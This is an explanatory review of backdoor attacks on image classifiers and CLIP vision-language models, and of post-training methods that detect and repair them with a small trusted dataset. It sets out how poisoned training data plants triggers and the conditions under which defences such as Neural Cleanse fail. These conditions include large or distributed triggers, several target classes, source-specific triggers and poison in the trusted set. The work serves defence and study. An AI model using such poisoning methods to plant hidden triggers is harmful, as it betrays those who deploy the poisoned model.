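# Detecting and repairing backdoored image and vision-language models after training, with a small trusted dataset

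## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model so that inputs carrying a particular mark, called the trigger, produce an output the attacker chose. Backdoors are hard to notice because image models are usually tested on ordinary images, and on inputs without the trigger a backdoored model does about as well as a clean one. Anyone who takes a finished model from someone else may have to check it for a backdoor and remove any they find, often with only the model and a small set of trusted images.

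*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the starting point for much later work. It used a dataset of 8,612 images to train a network that finds and classifies US road signs to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was on the sign. The attack copied training images, pasted the square onto the copies, changed their labels from "stop" to "speed limit" and trained the network on the result. The label that the attacker wants the network to give triggered inputs, here "speed limit", is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, so 50 altered examples in a set of 1,000 would be a rate of 5%.

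The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary training on the altered images creates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to write malicious code. Everything in those images except the square points to "stop", so the network can fit the false label only by relying on the square. Gu and colleagues found that a traffic-sign network trained this way had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. An attacker who controls the model file can also insert a backdoor without poisoned data, by editing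 the weights (the numbers that training sets) directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that need only a single flipped bit in the memory of the machine running the model.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A backdoored model's clean accuracy (CA) is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class.

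In a hypothetical example, a tester evaluates a classifier for ten kinds of road sign on 1,000 images, 100 of each kind. The target class is "speed limit". The model labels 940 of the clean images correctly, so its CA is 94%. To measure the ASR, the tester excludes the 100 speed-limit signs and adds the trigger to the other 900. The model classifies 855 of those as speed-limit signs, so the ASR is 855/900, or 95%.

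Leaving out the speed-limit signs matters when testing a repaired model. Suppose that after a repair only 18 of the 900 triggered images are still classified as "speed limit". The ASR is 2%, and the repair has worked. If the tester had included the 100 speed-limit signs, and the model still recognised 96 of them, the count would be 114 out of 1,000, or 11.4%. The backdoor would seem partly active, even though most of those 114 classifications are correct. A successful repair shouldn't be expected to bring the ASR to exactly zero, since every classifier misclassifies some images as the target class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, measured 0.44% on a model with no backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes.

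Published figures do not all follow this convention. Zeng and colleagues leave out the target class for most of the attacks they compare, while Abbasi and colleagues' formula uses the whole test set. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) averages one set of results over the seven of sixteen traffic sign classes on which its attack worked best. ASRs are therefore safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

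A bigger difficulty is that computing the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a defender does not. The defender can measure only CA, which a backdoor hardly changes, so a good score on a validation set is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. In experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

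### The attacks that serve as test cases

Papers on defence tend to use the same few backdoors. The simplest is a patch trigger, now known as BadNets, which is a small pattern confined to one region of the image, such as a yellow square or a few bright pixels in a corner. Someone who looks through the training data can spot it because the images plainly don't match their labels, but a defender who has only the model does not know the trigger's shape, colour or location.

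The Blended attack, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a second picture faintly into the original image. In the paper, this second picture is a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. The triggered image is αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original image, k is the pattern and α is a number between 0 and 1. People tend to overlook the pattern when α is small. The attacker can train with a small α and use a larger one later, when fewer people are looking. This distributed trigger covers the whole image, so there is no suspicious region to find.

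The attack by Barni and colleagues, which later papers call SIG, uses a trigger of faint stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave across the picture. The attacker adds the stripes only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels alone, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. Attacks of this kind are called "clean-label", and those that change labels are called "dirty-label". SIG needs many poisoned images because the true features of the class already predict the label, so training does little to make the network learn the stripes. Barni and colleagues altered a fifth or more of the target class.

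*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly without adding anything to it. The trigger is the same smooth distortion each time, which might make a round sign slightly less round. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to tell genuine images from altered ones. They were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier triggers in the same test. Methods that search for a patch also miss the distortion, partly because Nguyen and Tran trained the network to respond only to this distortion and ignore random ones.

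Narcissus, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, keeps the labels correct yet needs very few poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues compute the trigger on a stand-in model to strengthen the features that distinguish the target class, whereas the other attackers choose a pattern more or less arbitrarily. During training, the trigger changes each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Altering 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, gave an ASR of 97.36%, while none of the other clean-label attacks they ran at that rate exceeded 6%. They argue that such a trigger is hard to remove because it resembles a real feature of the class, so attempts to remove it damage accuracy first.

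### What the defender holds, and what is out of reach

The defender has the model's weights and can run, inspect and modify the model. The defender also has a trusted set, a small collection of data believed to be free of poison, but has no access to the training data, no control over the training and no knowledge of the trigger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes this setting and argues that its requirements are not unusual. The trusted images need not come from the original training set, only from the same domain. For example, if the maker of a dog-breed classifier trained it on one database, the defender can take trusted images from another.

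The trusted set is usually too small to train a replacement for the suspect model from scratch. A defender with enough trusted data to do that would have no reason to accept a stranger's model. The defender may also lack the computing power to train a new one.

Other defences act at other points, and they need things that this defender lacks.

| Where the defence acts | What it does | What it needs |
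|---|---|---|
| Before training | Looks for poisoned examples in the training data and removes them | The training data |
| During training | Changes the procedure so that the model does not pick up the backdoor | The training data and control of the training |
| After training | Tests the finished model and repairs it | The weights and, usually, a trusted set |
| In use | Screens each incoming input for signs of a trigger | A place in the running system |

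Screening inputs is the only other option that someone with a finished model may have. It catches triggered inputs one at a time but leaves the backdoor in place, so the operator has to keep screening for as long as the model is in use.

Researchers have put most of their effort into post-training defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and classed nearly 60% of the defences as post-training and 33% as acting during training. The 60% probably includes some defences that screen live inputs, since they treat such screening as a separate question. They think too much of the effort goes into post-training defences, because a defender who waits for the finished model accepts that the attack has already succeeded, and they regard defences at earlier stages as more effective.

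That advice seems right for people who train their own models, but many people don't. Some send their data and a network design to a contractor and get weights back, and a dishonest contractor can poison the data after it arrives. Others download a model from a public repository and adapt it. Gu and colleagues tested this second case by retraining the final layers of their backdoored US sign reader on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the old trigger was added to them, so the retraining had not removed the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues also describe phone app users, who never see the training data, and owners of old systems whose training data is lost. If the attacker edited the weights directly, even a complete, clean training set would not reveal the backdoor.

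### How CLIP classifies, and how a backdoor gets into it

The classifiers so far have a fixed list of classes built into their last layer. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) does not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of two networks: an image encoder f, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers, and a text encoder g, which turns a text t into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well picture and text match:

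$$
\mathrm{sim}(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}
$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

In training, CLIP takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes all N × N similarities between the images and captions. It uses these to pick out each image's caption from the N captions and each caption's image from the N images. The training loss averages the errors in both directions, which raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion comparisons.

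To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes one short text per class, usually with the template "A photo of a {object}" (*Generative Models*, 2026). CLIP encodes the texts and the picture and returns the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no training examples for the task. Switching to new classes requires only new texts.

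In a made-up example, a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.21 with "a photo of a cat". CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. At the cap, the scores are 27 and 21, and "dog" gets more than 99% of the probability. Because small differences in angle decide the answer, a trigger can reverse it by turning the picture's arrow slightly towards "cat".

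To plant such a trigger, an attacker adds it to some training images and pairs them with captions about the target. Carlini and Terzis (2021) note in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that, unlike with an ordinary classifier, training can fit a false pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, and this attack needs the image's to move. They therefore used many different captions for the target, which made it easier to fit the pairs by moving the triggered images. With a small checkerboard patch and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset, they reached an ASR of about 50%. In their model, the similarity between two unrelated natural images was typically about 0.1, but it rose to 0.78 when both images carried the trigger.

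*CleanCLIP* (2023) sets up most of its test cases the same way, by adding a trigger to 1,500 images from that dataset and replacing each caption with one for the target class. In the clean-label form, which *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes, the attacker adds the trigger to images whose captions already name the target and leaves the text unchanged.

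Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) can also be measured on CLIP once the tester has fixed a set of written labels. However, the possible targets are harder to list. A defender can try every target class in a classifier with ten outputs, but the target of a backdoor in CLIP may be anything a caption can describe.

### Test, repair, check

The defender first tests the model, using its weights and the trusted set to decide whether it contains a backdoor and, if possible, to work out the target class and something close to the trigger. If the test finds a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues recommend discarding the model and getting another from a more trustworthy source, which is sound advice where such a source exists.

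Where it does not, the second task is repair, which means changing the weights until the trigger stops working while losing as little CA as possible. Preserving CA matters because resetting the network to random weights would also remove the backdoor, but would destroy the model's accuracy.

The third task is to check the repair. The strongest evidence would be the ASR with the attacker's own trigger, but the defender still does not have that trigger. The defender has to rely on a substitute trigger or on signs of the backdoor inside the model, and an attacker who expected the check may have prepared for both.

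## Choosing the trusted dataset

A defender can use the trusted set to test candidate triggers on ordinary images, to keep the model accurate during repair, and to help decide how abnormal a model must look to be classified as backdoored. Data that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

### What each job needs

To search for a trigger, the defender looks for a single change that sends nearly all of a set of images to the same class. The search never uses the true class of an image, so the images need no labels. They may not even have to resemble the ones the model was built for. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searched with 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, none of which showed a class under test. The paper examined versions of CLIP in which a provider had trained only a small network that adjusts the written labels, and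 the backdoors planted there for the study also work on unrelated pictures. Cutting the set to 500 images lowered the attack success rate of the reconstructed triggers by 5–10%, and cutting it to 100 lowered it by 50–60%, probably because a change can fit a few pictures without working on others.

Unrelated images are a riskier choice against what Abad and colleagues call a source-specific attack, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. If a trigger turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, a search using photographs of dogs and kitchens may well miss it.

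Repair is more demanding than detection, because something has to keep the model's answers correct while its weights change. Labels usually do this, or captions in the case of CLIP. When Jindal and colleagues moved from detection to repair, they needed labelled images from the customer's own task. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) is a partial exception. It uses distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, so the suspect model supplies the answers. These are mostly right as long as the images carry no trigger. The method removed six kinds of backdoor from classifiers for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German road signs, with little loss of CA. It also worked with images from a different distribution.

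The defender should also keep some labelled images out of the repair to measure CA afterwards. With a thousand images, the defender can measure an accuracy of 60% only to within about three percentage points either way, and so may miss a small loss.

Setting a detection threshold may require models as well as images. By default, Jindal and colleagues flag a model when one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average for all classes, which requires no extra data. They recommend calibrating that threshold on a small set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Few defenders have such a set, and training one takes labelled data and computing time. Defences that score individual inputs are easier to calibrate because they need only clean, unlabelled images. Those images should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, and there must be enough of them. With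 100 images and an allowed false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

### How much data the methods use

Repairs for ordinary classifiers need little trusted data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran two well-known repairs, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, with 1,000 road-sign images. They note that a clean set of less than 1% of the training data can be enough, which for CIFAR-10 would mean fewer than 500 images.

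The amounts vary far more for CLIP. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces RVPT, which freezes the model and trains a small set of extra inputs to the layers of its image encoder. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) perturbs clean images to shift their embeddings, then trains the encoder to undo the shift. It compares this method with *InverTune* (2025), which first reconstructs the trigger, and with two methods that fine-tune CLIP on clean image-caption pairs. Of these two, CleanCLIP adds heavily altered copies of the images and captions, while PAR, from *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model. ImageNet, in the table, is a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

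| Method | Kind of data | Per class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, I-BAU (classifiers) | Labelled road signs | About 23 | 1,000 |
| CLIP-Inspector (trigger search only) | Unlabelled, unrelated images | No classes | 1,000 |
| RVPT | Labelled images from the task | 16 | 592 for 37 pet breeds; 16,000 for ImageNet |
| GARD | Labelled ImageNet images | 20 | 20,000 |
| InverTune | ImageNet images | 50 on average | 50,000 |
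| CleanCLIP, PAR | Image-caption pairs | No classes | 250,000 in Singh and colleagues' tests; 500,000 in Wang and colleagues' |

Whether the larger trusted sets count as small depends on what they are compared with. A set of 500,000 pairs is 1/800 the size of the 400 million pairs on which Radford and colleagues trained CLIP, but it is ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set and has as many pairs as Wang and colleagues used to plant four of their six backdoors. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 28 hours to look through GARD's 20,000 images and more than 17 forty-hour weeks to look through 500,000. A set that large is small only in the sense that it is too small to train CLIP from scratch, and probably nobody has checked every item in it.

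### What more data buys

Wang and colleagues repaired the same two backdoored CLIP models with trusted sets of four sizes, each balanced across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One model had a backdoor from dual-embedding BadCLIP, an attack by Liang and colleagues that optimises a small patch so that the model embeds images containing it near the target's pictures and captions. The other had a backdoor from BadVision, whose optimised trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

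| Trusted images (per class) | Dual-embedding BadCLIP: CA | ASR | BadVision: CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60.58% | 99.94% | 61.30% | 99.56% |
| 1,000 (1) | 57.09% | 14.62% | 59.81% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 (5) | 58.59% | 3.75% | 59.28% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 (10) | 58.13% | 2.10% | 59.68% | 15.91% |
| 20,000 (20) | 61.01% | 0.82% | 60.39% | 0.63% |

A thousand images were enough to greatly weaken the patch trigger, but they had little effect on the distributed one. Against BadVision, even 10,000 images left about one in six triggered images classified as the target. The BadVision model's clean accuracy stayed within about one point across all four repairs, so a defender could not have used it to tell which repairs had worked.

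Some of the gain may come from longer training. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64. If they kept that schedule for the smaller sets, the run with 1,000 images made about 160 weight updates and the run with 20,000 made over 3,000. They do not report a run that used few images but made as many updates as the larger run, which would separate the effect of more images from that of longer training.

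The amount needed also depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues found that RVPT with one labelled image per class reduced the ASR of BadNets and Blended almost to zero. Reducing the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP below 5% took eight images per class, and the defence stopped improving beyond 32. CleanCLIP-style fine-tuning is much less effective against several attacks when it has only GARD's 20,000 images.

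### Poison in the trusted set

The worst failure occurs when the trusted set contains the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues added a few triggered images from other classes, labelled as the target class, to their 20,000 clean images and repaired the dual-embedding BadCLIP model with the mixture. One poisoned image raised the ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two raised it to 68.68%, five to 83.08% and twenty to 98.80%, which is close to no repair at all. CA stayed between 60% and 61% throughout. They suggest that the poisoned images reinforce the link between trigger and target during the repair. Adding one poisoned image did at least as much harm as cutting the clean set from 20,000 images to 1,000, although they tested only this one attack.

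Classifier repairs have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Zeng and colleagues tested repairs on a road-sign model with a BadNets backdoor and an ASR of 97.4%. Neural Cleanse cut the ASR to 18.83% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 62.67% when 30 of the 1,000 were poisoned. With I-BAU, eight poisoned images raised the ASR after repair from 12.58% to 81.82%. The researchers attribute the difference to I-BAU adding its simulated trigger to fewer trusted images, so the poisoned images outweigh its corrections sooner. Poisoned images also weaken detection by MNTD, which classifies whole models as clean or backdoored. It scored 99.92 with clean data and 62.78 with ten poisoned images in 1,000, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

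Checking images by eye does not reliably find the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. Across ten attacks that change both image and label, the labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. That would leave about 11 in the set, more than the eight that defeated I-BAU on road signs. The labellers missed over 86% when attacks changed only the image, close to the 90% or so that random guessing would miss. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones, but the study did not test this.

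Standard outlier filters did no better, and several were worse than picking at random. When one of them was used to select 100 clean images of the target class from data poisoned with Narcissus, all 100 images it selected were poisoned.

### How Meta-Sift extracts a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift for people who have only contaminated data. It relies on the fact that poisoned examples do not fit with clean ones. To a model trained on clean road signs, a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" is simply a mistake, and the model's loss on it (the penalty for a wrong prediction) is high. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the division of the data at which a model trained on one part does worst on the other:

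$$
\max_{B}\sum_{z\notin B}L(\theta^*(B),z),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)
$$

Here B is the part of the dataset used for training, z is a labelled image, θ stands for the model's weights and L is the loss. B must contain the same number of images from every class and, assuming most of the data is clean, at least half of all the images.

Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one part or the other. A small second network computes the weight from the image's current loss. The procedure first trains the classifier briefly on all the images. It then alternates between training the classifier on the weighted images and adjusting the second network so that images with low weights have a high loss. It repeats this process several times from different random starts, combines the weights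 and keeps the highest-weighted images of each class. Zeng and colleagues report subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

Meta-Sift needs a dataset that contains both poisoned and clean examples, because it works by contrasting them. For a backdoored model, that dataset is the training data, which a defender who has only the finished model does not have. This defender could still use Meta-Sift on another untrusted dataset, such as labelled images from the web.

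### Missing classes and mismatched images

A trusted set may lack the target class, since the defender doesn't know which class that is, but this matters little for removing the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 target-class images from the trusted set, GARD cut the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP to 0.03%, slightly lower than with the full set. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with RVPT, which cut the same attack's ASR to 3.39% without the target class and 2.76% with it.

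The more likely harm is lower accuracy. RVPT's CA on 37 pet breeds fell by about two points when one breed was missing from the trusted dataset. On ImageNet, average CA can hide such damage, because completely losing one of the 1,000 classes would lower it by at most 0.1 points. Neither group removed many classes at once, so these results don't cover a defender who has images of only half the classes.

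Labelled images from the wrong distribution also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tuned a BadNets-backdoored CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on the pet breeds. Its CA was 82.65%, compared with 88.60% after tuning on pets, and its ASR was 2.86% instead of 0.30%. The loss was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, where CA fell from 31.47% before the repair to 16.52% after it. The data must also be in the form the task needs. To test GARD on matching images with full captions, Wang and colleagues had to replace ImageNet, which has class names but no captions, with 20,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions.

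### Synthetic images

A defender who cannot find enough clean pairs can generate them. Singh and colleagues ran PAR with pairs from SynthCLIP, whose images come from text-to-image models, and compared the results with those from real pairs in Conceptual Captions. They tested two backdoored models, one triggered by a patch of thin coloured stripes and the other by the word "Watermarked" laid over the image. Before the repair, both had a CA of just over 59% and an ASR above 99%.

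| Trusted pairs | Stripes: CA | ASR | Text: CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real | 54.4% | 50.1% | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% | 49.5% | 5.9% |
| 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% | 49.3% | 5.2% |

The synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor but lowered CA on ImageNet by another four to seven points. PAR has a setting that trades CA for a lower ASR, and the synthetic runs may have ended up further along that tradeoff, so the result doesn't show that synthetic pairs are better at removal. When Singh and colleagues varied the setting on another CLIP model, real and synthetic data gave similar tradeoffs, with slightly lower CA for the synthetic data. In a separate test, finding the right caption for a picture, the synthetic pairs caused little or no loss of accuracy, which Singh and colleagues think may be due to the better captions in SynthCLIP.

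### Choosing at a given budget

A defender with 1,000 unlabelled images can search a CLIP model for a trigger but can do little to repair the model. If the model has one fixed task, the best next step is probably to label 16 images per class for RVPT, which is fewer than 600 images for 37 pet breeds. However, the repaired model will be fitted to that task. A defender who wants to keep CLIP's wider abilities needs something like GARD's 20,000 labelled images or several hundred thousand image-caption pairs, which may have to be synthetic.

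It is harder to decide whether to put the remaining effort into collecting more images or checking the ones already collected. Against dual-embedding BadCLIP, 5,000 clean images left an ASR of 3.75%, while 20,000 images with one poisoned image among them left 19.03%, so checking mattered more than quantity. Against BadVision, 5,000 clean images left an ASR of 61.10%, and only adding more images helped. Because the defender doesn't know which kind of trigger the model carries, the trusted dataset needs to be both large and clean. The surest way to achieve this is to collect images from a source the attacker could not have reached, such as the defender's own photographs.

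## Testing an image classifier for a backdoor

Most tests of trained classifiers use trigger inversion, the search for a single change that makes the classifier assign nearly all images to one class. A long enough search finds such a change for almost any class, with or without a backdoor. The tester therefore has to judge whether the change is so small, or works so well, that ordinary training is unlikely to explain it.

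### Searching for a trigger with Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most later work modifies or criticises. It relies on the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class. Making a clean road-sign classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh the features that identify, for example, a stop sign. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, adding the square is enough. The smallest change for the attacker's target class is therefore at most as large as the trigger, while the other classes have no such limit.

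Neural Cleanse treats each class t in turn as the possible target and searches for a mask m and a pattern p. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern holds a colour for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. The search minimises

$$
\min_{m,p}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1
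$$

Here X is the set of trusted images, f is the classifier and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss ℓ is high when the classifier doesn't output t. The last term is the size of the mask, which is the sum of its values, so a solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. Without that term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign.

The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts both by gradient descent. The number λ determines how heavily a larger mask is penalized. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the mask shrinks while the classifier still misclassifies more than 99% of the images carrying the trigger.

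The method was tested on six backdoored models. Four of them classified handwritten digits, German road signs and two collections of faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers that another research group had backdoored, with triggers covering 7% of the image. In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it, although it was sometimes much smaller. In the other two, it appeared somewhere else, looked different and was six to eleven times smaller than the attacker's. A recovered trigger can therefore reveal a backdoor and its target class without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

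Searching every class of a model that recognises 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 14.6 seconds per class. The researchers cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 with the smallest masks and another 100 picked at random for comparison.

### Deciding whether a mask is abnormally small

Once every class has a mask, Neural Cleanse looks for one that is much smaller than the rest. If sᵢ is the size of the mask for class i, the anomaly index of that class is

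$$
a_i=\frac{|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{median}(s)|
$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. A single extreme value hardly affects the MAD but would inflate the standard deviation. The factor 1.4826 expresses the index in standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2.

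Suppose a search on a ten-class model gives masks of size 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77 and 80. The median is 69. The distances from it are 54, 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 11, and their median is 6. The first class scores 54/(1.4826 × 6), or 6.07, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The next smallest mask, of size 60, scores 1.01.

Suppose the attacker had used a larger trigger and the first mask measured 58. The median and MAD stay the same, the class scores 1.24, and Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor even though the search found a trigger that works. With these other masks, the first class's mask would have to measure 51 or less for its score to cross the threshold.

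In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

### Why a threshold of 2 flags too many clean models

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. This probability applies to each class separately, but the test flags the model if any class exceeds the threshold.

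If the scores of clean classes were independent and normally distributed, each class would have a 2.28% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean. The chance that none of K classes did would be (1 − 0.0228)ᴷ, or 79.4% for ten classes. Neural Cleanse would therefore flag about 21% of clean ten-class models.

| Number of classes | Clean models flagged at threshold 2 | Threshold that would flag 5% of clean models |
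|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.6 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | Nearly all | 3.9 |

Real mask sizes don't meet these conditions, because they can't be negative and their distribution is lopsided. An index computed from only ten classes is also noisy. Results so far are mixed. In the backdoored model with 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 clean classes, not far from the 29 the calculation predicts. Yet in the clean version of the same model, no class had an index above 2, which would be almost impossible if the scores were independent and normal. Xiang and colleagues ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ten-class models, and each flagged between one and seven of the models.

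Raising the threshold also makes it easier to miss a backdoored model. The backdoored face recogniser scored 3.91, so a threshold strict enough for a thousand classes would have made it a borderline case.

A flag is even less informative about the probability that a model has a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) treats any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to be backdoored, but that probability also depends on how common backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 ten-class models had backdoors and the test detected all 10, a 21% false alarm rate would mean also flagging about 200 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

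### Triggers that break the method's assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that few classes are targets, that the trigger covers a small part of the image, and that the trigger works on images from every class except its target. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when each assumption fails.

On road-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the mask for the target class was no longer unusual once the white square trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits but 39% for the face recogniser, which had 1,283 classes. When a model has more classes, moving images into a clean class generally takes a larger mask, so the mask for a larger trigger is still unusually small by comparison.

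Detection is harder when several classes are targets, because their small masks lower the median. If five of the ten classes in the invented example were targets, with masks of size 15 to 19, and the other five had masks of 70, 72, 74, 77 and 80, the median would be 44.5 and the MAD 28. No small mask would score above 0.71. In the experiments, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes were targets. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target, so a defender could have seen the triggers by looking at the masks as well as the index.

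The most damaging case is a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from one class. A search that uses all the classes together finds no small mask, because the trigger doesn't work on most of the images. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and they found one such backdoor in a digit classifier this way. With 43 classes, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

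### Faint triggers and single source classes

For each pair of source class s and target class t, Xiang and colleagues look for a pattern v that, when added to images of class s, makes the classifier label at least 80% of them as t. The method assumes that the trigger is faint, but not that it is a patch, so the pattern may cover the whole image. They measure faintness by the pattern's overall strength, usually the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

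The search starts with no pattern and strengthens it step by step until it reaches 80%. The strength at that point goes into a statistical test designed for many comparisons. The method takes the reciprocal r of each strength, so that an unusually weak pattern becomes an unusually large number. A model with K classes gives K(K − 1) such numbers, which is 90 for ten classes. Xiang and colleagues set aside the K − 1 largest, since a backdoor with one target could have affected that many, and fit a probability distribution to the others. They correct the fit for the fact that it used only the lower part of the numbers. If G is the fitted cumulative distribution, the probability that the largest of all the numbers would be at least as large as the one observed, without any backdoor, is

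$$
p_{\max}=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}
$$

The method flags the model when this probability is below 0.05. With 90 pairs, even a value that only one natural pair in 1,000 would exceed is not enough to flag the model, because the formula gives 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%.

Leaving the largest numbers out of the fit greatly improves detection. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 numbers, the backdoored pairs made large values look normal, and the test detected only about half of the backdoored models.

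One study compared its backdoor detection method with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models, with 25 models in each group. It tested two triggers, one that changed four pixels and one that added a chessboard pattern over the whole image, too faint for people to see.

| Models | Xiang and colleagues' method | Neural Cleanse (default setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 23 of 25 detected | 9 of 25 detected |
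| Chessboard trigger, one source class | 23 of 25 detected | 4 of 25 detected |
| Chessboard trigger, nine source classes | 25 of 25 detected | 25 of 25 detected |
| No backdoor | 0 of 25 flagged | 4 of 25 flagged |

Neural Cleanse detected every chessboard backdoor that worked on all the non-target classes, even though the pattern covered the whole image. When the chessboard backdoor had only one source class, Neural Cleanse flagged backdoored models no more often than clean ones. In this comparison, the number of source classes affected detection far more than whether the trigger was a patch.

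The search by pairs needs few images. Accuracy on the four-pixel backdoors passed 80% with ten trusted images per class and levelled off above 25 per class. In these tests, the search took 698 seconds per model, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse, because moving one class is easier than moving nine at once.

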